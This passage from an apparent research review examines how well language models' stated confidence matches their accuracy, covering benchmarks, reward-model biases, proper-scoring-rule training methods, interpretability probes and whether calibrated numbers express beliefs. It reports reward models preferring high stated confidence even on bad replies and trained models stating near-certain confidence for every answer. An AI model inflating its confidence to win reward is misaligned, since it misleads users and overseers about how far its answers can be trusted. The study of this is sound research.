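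A model may have reason to treat the two cases differently. In ordinary use, a model that gets 73% of four-option questions right has good reason to be more confident in its own choice than in an option someone picked at random, which is right 25% of the time. The experiment removed this reason by placing every option in the model's turn, including those the model would never have chosen. Some of the additional confidence might have been appropriate in a real conversation.

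Tests without fixed options are more informative here because, according to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the models generated the answers themselves. Stated percentages were still higher in the assistant's turn, by 10 points on GSM8K, 8 on TruthfulQA and 17 on an open-ended version of MMLU. Average ECE was also higher, by 0.06 to 0.15. Tuned models therefore seem overconfident in answers they actually gave, though by less than the multiple-choice experiment suggests.

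The proposed remedy is to show the model its answer in the user's message before asking for a confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, subtracting the average improvement of 0.18 from the tuned models' ECE for stated percentages leaves about 0.43, close to the base models' 0.39. By this estimate, the remedy removes most of the harm from tuning, but the stated percentages are still badly calibrated.

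The confidences were also inconsistent with each other. Exactly one of the four options is right, so the confidences for a question should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the average total ranged from 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. The model rated each option separately, so it couldn't adjust its ratings to add up to 100%.

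### Dividing confidence among the alternatives

If a model's confidences add up to more than 1 because it considers one answer at a time, asking it to consider all the answers together should help. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) compared three prompts. The first asked for a single answer and a confidence, the second for two guesses with a probability each, and the third for every possible answer, with probabilities that sum to 1. The table shows their results on three sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, two of them medical.

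| Model | ECE, one guess | ECE, two guesses | ECE, all answers | AUROC, one guess | AUROC, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 | 0.648 | 0.760 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.241 | 0.195 | 0.143 | 0.689 | 0.733 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.313 | 0.302 | 0.171 | 0.656 | 0.680 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 | 0.658 | 0.670 |

When asked for one guess, GPT-4.1 was right 72% of the time but stated an average confidence of about 98%. Asking for a probability distribution over all the answers roughly halved its calibration error, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, while accuracy hardly changed. On questions without fixed options, where the prompt added "None of the above" to cover any answer the model had not listed, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.277 to 0.100.

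Much of this improvement seems to come from making the probabilities sum to 1. When the researchers dropped that requirement, GPT-4.1's ECE on the multiple-choice questions rose from 0.136 to 0.223 and its AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.680. When they then divided each probability by the total themselves, the ECE fell to 0.109 and the AUROC recovered to 0.750.

Dividing each stated confidence by the total across all answers can improve discrimination because it uses what the model stated about the alternatives. For example, a model might give its best answer 90% on two questions, but give the runner-up 80% on one and 5% on the other. After the division, the best answers get 53% and 95%. A prompt that asks for only one guess misses this difference because it doesn't collect the model's confidence in the runner-up.

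On questions without fixed options, dividing by the total worked less well than having GPT-4.1 produce a proper distribution (AUROC 0.674 against 0.718). The model may list poor alternatives or leave out good ones. Smaller models also remained badly calibrated on these questions. Qwen3 4B had an ECE of 0.331 even when it gave a full distribution.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer, in which they try alternatives and revisit earlier steps. Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether this helps. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six such models with ordinary tuned models built on the same base, all with 32 billion parameters. Each model had to answer, assess its confidence and pick one of ten ranges, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)".

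The reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons. The published tables give identical figures for two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, so the figures for at least one of them are probably wrong. Without those two models, the reasoning models still did better in 21 of 24 comparisons.

Higher accuracy can't explain all of the advantage. GLM-Z1, a reasoning model, correctly answered 57% of the questions in one factual set, while its ordinary counterpart GLM-4 correctly answered 64%. Yet GLM-Z1 had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

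Yoon and colleagues then removed parts of the reasoning of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen, and asked it again for its answer and confidence. Keeping only the steps that led directly to the answer raised the ECE on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161 and lowered the AUROC from 0.782 to 0.734. Removing only the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence had little effect, with an ECE of 0.063. Trying to find other answers was apparently the useful part of the reasoning, which fits the results of Wang, Ma and Liu.

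Removing hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" worsened calibration on TriviaQA, raising the ECE to 0.109. But it also improved the AUROC to 0.837, because the model now almost always stated 95% or 65% confidence and its answers at 95% were usually right.

Ordinary models also improved when the prompt contained three examples of this kind of reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. The benefit therefore comes at least partly from what the model writes before stating a number, and doesn't require special training.

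*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on five question sets and found that the models often stated confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. Calibration was good on older, easier sets such as MMLU and poor on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. For three of the four models, accuracy on a question set almost perfectly predicted the ECE on that set; Claude was a partial exception.

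The researchers also varied how long Claude and o3-mini reasoned. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, longer reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only a little, and the ECE rose by more than accuracy did. On questions that the models got wrong at every reasoning length, longer reasoning increased the calibration error by 7 points in o3-mini and 2 in Claude.

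This last result is less serious than it sounds. When every answer is wrong, the calibration error equals the average confidence. If more reasoning makes a model more accurate, its overall confidence should rise, and so will its confidence in its remaining mistakes unless it can recognize them. But the SimpleQA result is a real failure, because confidence rose without a matching gain in accuracy.

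The two studies are compatible because they asked different questions. Yoon and colleagues asked whether reasoning models state their confidence better than ordinary models do. Mei and colleagues asked whether reasoning models are well calibrated, and did not test ordinary models for comparison. Yoon and colleagues also found that their reasoning models rarely stated confidence below 55% and were much worse calibrated on the harder of their two factual sets. Forcing the models to continue reasoning did not reliably improve calibration further.

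Mei and colleagues found that having a second copy of the model look for flaws in the reasoning helped DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini but made Claude more overconfident. Both studies provide evidence about how good stated confidence can be, but neither compared it with answer-token probabilities, so they don't show which is the better measure in reasoning models.

### What decides the comparison

In many of these tests, a model's stated confidence hardly varies, so its ECE mostly reflects how difficult the questions are. For example, in the study by Proskurina and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.08, 0.23 and 0.15 on the three question sets, and its measured ECEs are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.16. Such a model looks well calibrated whenever its accuracy happens to be about 90%.

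The average level of confidence can also decide which measure has the lower expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a tuned model is right 70% of the time, gives every answer a token probability of 0.99 and always states 90% confidence. The token probabilities have an ECE of 0.29 and the stated confidence has an ECE of 0.20, although neither helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the token probabilities were all 0.80 instead, their ECE would be 0.10, lower than that of the stated confidence. Tuned models differ greatly in how concentrated their token probabilities are, so the measure with the lower ECE can change from one model family to another even if the models assess their answers equally well.

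This may explain part of the 2023 finding, since stated figures such as 90% are lower than the near-certain token probabilities of many tuned models. It can't explain all of it, because in some of Tian and colleagues' comparisons stated confidence was also better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Measures of that ability, such as the AUROC, avoid the problem, but fewer comparisons report them for both stated confidence and token probabilities. The table lists the conditions under which researchers have compared the two.

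| Source | Models | Questions and prompt | Measure | Which reading did better | Where the evidence is thin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Five RLHF models of 2023 | Short factual answers, one guess | ECE | Stated, in 12 of 15 comparisons | Ten samples per question |
| Tian and colleagues | The same | The same | Accuracy of the most confident answers | About even: stated in 8 of 15 | The measure also depends on overall accuracy |
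| Wang, Xiao and colleagues | Five commercial models, tested in 2026 | Open-ended questions, 50 samples | ECE | Sampled, in 12 of 15 | Models, questions and number of samples all differ from 2023 |
| Xiong and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Reasoning, law and ethics; one guess after step-by-step reasoning | ECE and AUROC | Sampled, on both | One model, five samples |
| Xiong and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | The same questions; several guesses | ECE and AUROC | Stated by a little on ECE, sampled on AUROC | The two readings used different prompts |
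| Kim and Kang | Five open models, 7–9B | Short answers, one guess | AUROC | Depends on the prompt used to read the token probability | Averages over small models |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Three tuned models, 7–8B | Multiple choice, confidence in a second step | ECE | Token probability in 8 of 9, one tie | Small models; calibration only |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Six tuned models, 4–70B | MMLU, each option rated separately | ECE | P(True), in all six | Models rate answers they would not have given |
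| Cacioli | Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA, minimal prompt | AUROC | First-token entropy | One small model, single-author preprint |

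## How a stated confidence is produced and trained

A tuned model generates a stated confidence such as "90%" token by token, just as it generates the rest of its reply. A model trained with RLHF tends to write the kind of figure that the reward favored, so whether the figure matches the model's accuracy depends on what was rewarded in training.

### The best number to state under different rewards

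Suppose a model gives an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If the reward model adds a bonus of 0.3 × *q* for confident wording, regardless of the answer's quality, the model gets the most reward by stating 1.0. The usual penalty for departing from the reference model would weaken this incentive, but with a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the bonus still multiplies the odds of writing "1.0" rather than "0.6" by about 3.3.

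A reward that depends on whether the answer is right can have the same fault. Suppose it adds the stated confidence *q* when the answer is right and subtracts *q* when it is wrong, so that confident mistakes are penalized most. If the answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, the average reward is 0.6*q* − 0.4*q* = 0.2*q*, and the best report is again 1.0. If the chance is 0.4, the best report is 0.

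The Brier rule instead charges the squared difference between the report and the outcome. The expected loss is

0.6 (1 − *q*)² + 0.4 *q*² = 0.24 + (*q* − 0.6)²

which is lowest at *q* = 0.6. The remaining 0.24 comes from the uncertainty of the outcome, and no report can remove it.

| Stated confidence | Average bonus for confident wording | Average reward, plus *q* if right and minus *q* if wrong | Expected Brier loss |
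|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Ordinary RLHF doesn't use a proper scoring rule, which is a rule under which the best report is always the reporter's own probability. People compare whole replies, few of which state a confidence, so the reward model has to score stated confidences by extrapolating from what it has learned about tone and quality. A tuned model may still state well-calibrated confidences, as GPT-4 did on TriviaQA in 2023, but the training objective doesn't guarantee it.

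### Reward models that prefer high confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how reward models respond to stated confidence. They used RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") reply. They added an instruction to state a confidence from 0 to 10 and attached a random high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) figure to the replies. In two of the tests, the reward model compared two copies of the same reply that differed only in this figure. In another, the chosen reply had the low figure and the rejected reply had the high one.

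| Reward model | Prefers the chosen reply, no figures attached | Prefers the chosen reply when it has the low figure | Prefers the high figure on a chosen reply | Prefers the high figure on a rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 92% | 41% | 97% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | 83% | 48% | 97% | 94% |
| Tulu 2 7B, trained with DPO | 75% | 64% | 60% | 59% |

It is reasonable to favor high confidence on good replies, but the first two models almost always favored it on bad replies too. Even a random confidence score made ArmoRM prefer the worse reply in most pairs. The bias was much weaker in Tulu 2, a language model whose DPO training makes it an implicit reward model.

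Leng and colleagues propose two fixes for training with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF. The first, PPO-M, trains the reward model further on copies of the same reply with high and low stated confidence, so that it scores the high-confidence copy higher for chosen replies and the low-confidence copy higher for rejected ones. Afterwards, the Llama reward model scored the high-confidence copy higher for only 38% of rejected replies, and it picked the chosen reply about as accurately as before when no confidence was stated.

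The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged. The software removes the stated confidence from the reply, obtains a score *r̂* for what remains, and compares this with a running average of recent scores, *r̄*. The model then earns

*r* = *r̂* + 2 (*r̂* − *r̄*)(*s* − 0.5)

where *s* is the stated confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A reply that scores one point above average gains another point if the model states full confidence, and loses a point if it states none. Neither repair needs questions with known answers.

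The table averages the results for Llama 3 8B over six question sets, with step-by-step reasoning before each answer.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 58.3% | 0.348 | 0.570 |
| PPO | 64.4% | 0.298 | 0.579 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 63.9% | 0.348 | 0.538 |
| PPO-M | 66.1% | 0.256 | 0.573 |
| PPO-C | 65.8% | 0.208 | 0.575 |

Ordinary PPO lowered this model's ECE in nine of the twelve tests (six question sets, each with and without reasoning), although Leng and colleagues write that it makes calibration worse. It raised Mistral 7B's ECE slightly in eight of the twelve. The PPO prompts in these runs didn't ask for a confidence, so the reward model's bias had little chance to affect the confidence the models stated.

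The harm is clearer in the third row, where a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence and the uncorrected reward model scored the replies. In three of the twelve tests of the model trained this way, ECE and accuracy add up to exactly 1 and AUROC is 0.5. A model would get these figures if it stated a confidence of 10 out of 10 for every answer, which is the best policy when reward rises with stated confidence.

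PPO-M and PPO-C both lowered the ECE, but in Llama they left the AUROC about the same as under ordinary PPO, so they mainly reduced the general level of confidence. In Mistral, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.60. The PPO-C reward changes linearly with *s*, so the best report is 10 for any reply with an above-average expected score and 0 for any other. This means the formula is not a proper scoring rule. PPO-M has a similar limit, since its training pairs show the reward model whether confidence should be high or low but never that it should be an intermediate value, such as 6 out of 10.

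In practice, the trained models stayed far from either extreme policy. On GSM8K's math problems without step-by-step reasoning, Llama after PPO-M was right 12% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.84, so it probably still stated about 96% confidence on average.

Leng and colleagues also added the same comparisons of high and low confidence figures to DPO. For Mistral 7B with reasoning, this lowered the average ECE from 0.329 to 0.184 and raised the AUROC from 0.564 to 0.657. Further DPO on the same replies without the confidence comparisons gave an ECE of 0.241 and an AUROC of 0.609, so about half of the improvement came from the additional preference data and the rest from the comparisons.

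### Paying for calibrated statements

When software can check the answers to questions, the reward can include a proper scoring rule. Developers already use such questions to train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't depend on confidence, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

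Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to write an answer and a confidence *q*, and subtracted the Brier loss from the usual reward:

*R* = *z* − (*q* − *z*)²

where *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)². The best report is *q* = *p*, which leaves *p*². A model choosing between an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right and one with a 0.4 chance can therefore expect at most 0.36 from the first and 0.16 from the second, so it has no reason to give the worse answer.

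The reward for correctness is needed because the Brier loss alone would favor answers that are certain to be wrong. Such an answer, given with a confidence of 0, has a loss of 0, while an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right, given with a confidence of 0.6, has an expected loss of 0.24. Adding this reward doesn't solve the problem for every proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, the loss is −log *q* for a right answer and −log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, where *q* is the stated confidence. With a reward of 1 for correctness, the 0.6 answer scores 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average, while the wrong answer still scores 0. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded rules like the Brier rule avoid the problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

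The researchers trained the Qwen2.5 7B base model with no penalty for moving away from the original. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. To make some answers uncertain, the researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. They did not train on the other six question sets in the table.

| Reading | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE | AUROC |
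|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, answer-token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLVR, separate trained classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After RLVR, the model apparently stated a confidence close to 100% for almost every answer, since its accuracy and ECE add up to 1 on HotpotQA and nearly 1 on the other sets. RLCR made the model's stated confidence well calibrated on HotpotQA and much more informative on both groups of questions, with little or no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, its ECE was still high, at 0.21.

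On HotpotQA, the answer-token probabilities after RLVR were just as overconfident as the stated figures, but they separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did. They were close to 1 because the model usually settled on an answer while reasoning, before writing it out. This is what one would expect if training had compressed the information in the token probabilities without removing it. On the other six datasets, RLCR's stated confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

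RLCR's prompt also asks the model to analyze its uncertainty before it states a confidence. Damani and colleagues separated the effect of this analysis from that of the reward on HotpotQA. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward. When the RLCR model gave different answers to the same HotpotQA question in repeated runs, its confidences in them added up to about 1, as they should. On less familiar questions, the totals were often higher.

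Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. For a stated confidence *q*, their reward is 2*q* − *q*² if the answer is right and −*q*² if it is wrong, which is equivalent to RLCR's. On factual questions, training reduced the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly to 35.8%. At that accuracy, a model that gave every answer the same confidence could do no better than a Brier score of 0.230, so the stated confidences also helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The share of wrong answers given with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

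A proper scoring rule also works without reinforcement learning. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions, checked the answers, and then looked at the probability the model put on each number from 0 to 100 at the point where it writes its confidence. If *w*ᵢ is the probability of writing *i* percent, the loss is

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ (*z* − *i*/100)²

which is the Brier loss the model can expect from its own choice of number. Lin and colleagues had trained GPT-3 to state its average accuracy on a whole type of question, but this loss needs only the information that each answer was right or wrong.

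The loss also penalizes a model for varying its report at random. If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, a model that writes "40%" half the time and "80%" the other half states 60% on average, but its expected loss is 0.28, compared with 0.24 if it always writes "60%". Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to the true chance.

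The researchers trained three tuned models on HotpotQA and tested them on it and four other question sets. The average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.439 to 0.188 in Ministral 8B, and from 0.378 to 0.287 in Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen remained badly overconfident even on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.421, so a loss with the right minimum doesn't ensure that training reaches it. Models trained to write percentages also got better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones when asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, which suggests they had learned more than which digits to write.

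### Why the numbers bunch together

Reinforcement learning can adjust only the confidence values that a model actually writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each training question from three recent reasoning models in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026). All three models mostly stated a few high values, for wrong answers as well as right ones, and fewer than 5% of their stated confidences were below 0.5. When the researchers trained one of the models, Qwen3 8B, with RLCR's reward, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise during training, and it kept using only a few different values.

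Training can be slow to correct a stated confidence when the model rarely writes the better figure. In a simplified model of the training, the push towards writing a figure more often equals its current probability multiplied by how much more reward it earns than average. Suppose a model writes "0.95" 99% of the time and "0.6" 1% of the time, for answers that are right 60% of the time. The expected Brier loss is 0.363 for "0.95" and 0.24 for "0.6", so "0.6" is better, but the push towards it is only about 0.001. If the model wrote both figures equally often, the push would be about 25 times as strong. If training samples 16 answers to a question, there is about an 85% chance that none of them contains "0.6".

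Wang and colleagues therefore added a stage of supervised training, called CalibSFT, before the reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60% were right, the right answers got a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average target was 0.6. Because 61% of the targets were 0 or 1, they selected equal numbers of examples for every target value. The model learned the confidence figures from all the selected examples, but the reasoning only from those with right answers.

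| Qwen3 8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC | ECE, other questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tuned model | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| RLVR | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Combining CalibSFT with reinforcement learning gave the best results on every measure. On unfamiliar questions, CalibSFT alone improved calibration but made the stated confidence less informative, which reinforcement learning then corrected. Using CalibSFT before four other methods that reward calibrated confidence also improved the average ECE and average AUROC of each. So the confidence figures a model tends to write before reinforcement learning matter as well as the reward.

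Cacioli's experiment with Gemma 3 4B shows that training a model to state its confidence depends heavily on examples of low confidence. He preregistered a plan to label each question with the share of ten sampled answers that were correct, and to train only on questions whose most common answer was right. Nearly all of the remaining labels were high, and the AUROC of the stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When he added the excluded questions, it rose to 0.774. A control trained on shuffled labels scored 0.501, so the model had learned more than the format for stating confidence. After training with the added questions, however, the model stated either 5% or 95% for almost every answer, and its accuracy had fallen by 7.5 percentage points. Cacioli added these questions after seeing the first result, and describes the change as exploratory.

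Another proposal from September 2026, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), drops the written number, arguing that sampling it as text causes two problems. Random variation adds to the Brier loss, as in the example of the model that alternates between 40% and 80%. And because a sampled number doesn't change smoothly with the network's weights, reinforcement learning can use only the reward the number received, with no direct measure of how to change the weights to improve it. A model can avoid the random variation by always writing the same figure for a given answer. It could still use many figures across answers, but in the paper's tests the models used only a few, even after RLCR.

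Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, which have no other use. After the model has written its answer and an analysis of its uncertainty, the software reads the probabilities of the two tokens and computes

*c* = *p*(H) / [ *p*(H) + *p*(L) ]

as the confidence. Training moves *c* directly towards a target that, like CalibSFT's, mixes the result of the answer with the success rate on the question. Fan and colleagues report that CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods they compared in mathematics and programming.

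This readout closely resembles P(True), with tokens that get their meaning entirely from training. A token probability can therefore be well calibrated too, if it is trained for that purpose with a proper scoring rule. ConfTuner also weakens the second objection to written numbers, because it computes its loss from the probabilities of all possible numbers and so has a direct gradient. It can do this because it trains on answers the model has already given and each confidence level is a single token. CREDO's practical disadvantage is that somebody has to read the output layer. Outside users of commercial models often can't, so they need the company to convert the result into text.

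### Where the number comes from inside the model

Researchers can use two kinds of experiment to investigate what a model's stated confidence depends on. A transformer processes text in layers, and at each token every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. In the first kind of experiment, researchers fit a formula, called a linear probe, that predicts something from the activations, such as whether the answer is right. If the probe works, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it when it states its confidence. To find out whether it does, researchers need the second kind of experiment, in which they change the activations and see whether the stated confidence changes.

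In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether a model works out its confidence only when someone requests it, or already does so around the time it answers. They mainly used the company's own Gemma 3 27B and questions from TriviaQA. Their prompts placed the request after the answer. A language model processes each token using only the text before it, so anything it computes at the line break straight after the answer can't depend on the request.

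The researchers computed the average difference between activations in high-confidence and low-confidence cases, then steered the model by adding or subtracting this difference at different token positions and layers. Steering at the line break after the answer raised or lowered the stated confidence most in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon just before the stated confidence worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token immediately after the line break had no effect, which suggests that the line break and the colon have a specific role.

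Next, the researchers replaced the activations of the answer tokens with averages from other questions, so that the model could no longer assess its answer. Its stated confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations in a single layer at the line break brought back part of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the neighboring token brought back almost none.

To test whether the line break holds only a copy of the answer, the researchers transferred its activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence case lowered the model's stated confidence in an answer it had originally given high confidence, although the question and answer in the text had not changed. Transfers between two high-confidence cases had much less effect, so the transferred activations carried at least some information about confidence.

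Kumaran and colleagues also blocked particular tokens from using information from others. With a short prompt asking for a number from 0 to 9, blocking the final colon from using information from the line break changed the stated number in about 21% of cases, against about 10% for a control. Blocking the colon from using information from the question and answer had no more effect than the control. With a longer prompt, blocking the line break made no difference either. They suggest that the information can reach the colon through the many tokens in between. They describe the stored assessment as the main route, but not necessarily the only one. Most of the results also held in Qwen2.5 7B and in a reasoning model, Magistral Small.

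Stated confidence and the answer's token probabilities reflect partly different information. Steering and replacing the activations from which the model chooses the first word of its answer had no detectable effect on stated confidence, which should have changed if it only reported those probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. The average log-probability of the answer separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71.

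Decoding alone can mislead. In the same study, probes could recover both stated confidence and correctness from places where steering had no effect, such as the token after the line break.

### An accuracy signal that the number leaves out

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for a signal of accuracy that models fail to express. They asked each of three models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, every question 50 times and trained probes to predict how often the model was right. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with the model's actual accuracy. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when it was asked, without answering the question, how likely it was to answer correctly.

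Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space. The cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence separately, and that it is overconfident because it fails to use information it already has when it states its confidence.

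The angle between the probes' directions is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because whether two probes give similar results also depends on how the activations vary. Suppose one probe reads only the first of two activations and the other reads only the second. Their directions are at right angles, but if the two activations have a correlation of 0.9, so do the probes' results. Measures such as the AUROC give better evidence that stated confidence is weakly related to accuracy, because they compare the two directly.

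The relation also changed with the prompt. Using directions computed from the difference between high and low cases, Miao and Ungar found a cosine of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination" and infer that solving the problem disrupts the confidence signal. This inference seems to conflict with the better calibration that Yoon and colleagues found in models that reason at length, though the models and prompts were different.

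The confidence direction causally affects the number a model states. Adding it to the activations raised Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence on math problems from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. Directions computed in base models also changed stated confidence in their tuned versions. Llama's tuned version stated 88% on average without steering, and between 11% and 96% with it. Tuning therefore preserved at least part of the mechanism that sets the number, even though the tuned model normally stated high confidence.

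Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to estimate the chance that an answer was right and steered the stated confidence towards that estimate. They report that this improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. The result shows that the activations contain information about accuracy and that steering can make the stated confidence reflect it. It doesn't show that the model used this information on its own, because the researchers trained the probe on questions with known results and connected its estimate to the stated confidence themselves.

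Cacioli's probes give similar evidence from Gemma 3 4B. The best probe, in a middle layer, had an AUROC of 0.837, far above that of the model's stated confidence. According to Cacioli, *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) also identified circuits that causally inflate stated confidence in wrong answers. If that result holds more widely, some overconfidence comes from identifiable parts of the network that raise the stated number, rather than from a lack of information about which answers are wrong.

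Training with a proper scoring rule might build the missing connection. Guo and colleagues examined their model before and after such training using the logit lens, which converts the activations of intermediate layers into token probabilities as if they came from the last layer. Before training, the late layers gave higher probability to digits that express high confidence, whether the answer was right or wrong. After training, they gave higher probability to low digits for many wrong answers, although the activations as a whole had changed little. The late layers changed much more when the researchers instead trained the model to write a marker at doubtful steps in its reasoning.

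Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a confidence signal the model already had. Their measurements fit this explanation, but they show where the activations differ without testing what causes the new confidence numbers. The training might also have taught the model new cues about which questions it tends to get wrong. One could test this by taking the original model's activations from before the late layers and transferring them into the trained model. If the trained late layers then produced well-calibrated numbers, the information must have been there before training.

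## Whether a calibrated report expresses a credence

Suitable training can make a model's stated confidence match its accuracy. Whether the number then expresses a credence, a degree of belief, is a separate question. The inference from the 2023 finding to that conclusion has three premises:

1. After preference training, a model's answer-token probabilities no longer match how often its answers are right.
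2. The same model's stated confidence matches its accuracy better.
3. When two readings of a model's confidence differ, the one that matches accuracy better expresses what the model believes.
4. Therefore, the model's stated confidence expresses its credence.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The first premise holds for most of the tuned models that researchers have measured. The second holds only for some models, questions and prompts. Even where both hold, the argument depends on the third premise, which also assumes that the model has a credence and that one of the two readings expresses it.

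The conclusion has two alternatives. Stated confidence may be fallible evidence of a credence inside the model, much as a person's remarks are evidence of what the person thinks. Or the model may have no single credence, because different questions and measurements draw on different internal states.

### Why better calibration does not identify belief

Suppose a tuned model gives its answers to two-option questions a token probability of 0.99, states 95% confidence and is right 86% of the time. Its stated confidence is better calibrated, so by the third premise it expresses the model's belief. A researcher then divides the logits by 2.5, which turns 0.99 into 0.86. Now the token probability is better calibrated, and the premise implies that it expresses the belief instead, even though nothing in the model has changed.

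The premise gives odd results even if only unscaled probabilities count, on the grounds that training uses a temperature of 1. In the tests by Tian and colleagues, Claude 1's stated confidence had lower calibration error than its sampled probabilities on TriviaQA, but higher error on SciQ. Claude 1 would then express its beliefs about trivia in words and its beliefs about science in token probabilities. Averaging over all questions doesn't help, because the result would depend on how many questions of each kind the researcher included.

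A believer can also be badly calibrated. Suppose a doctor is 95% sure of a diagnosis, but the diagnoses she is that sure of are right only 70% of the time. A statistician who knows her record would say 70%, which is better calibrated, but the doctor's credence is still 95%, and it explains why she doesn't order another test. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber et al., 2024) makes the related point that a false belief is defective but is still a belief. For the same reason, overconfident token probabilities could be the credences of an overconfident model.

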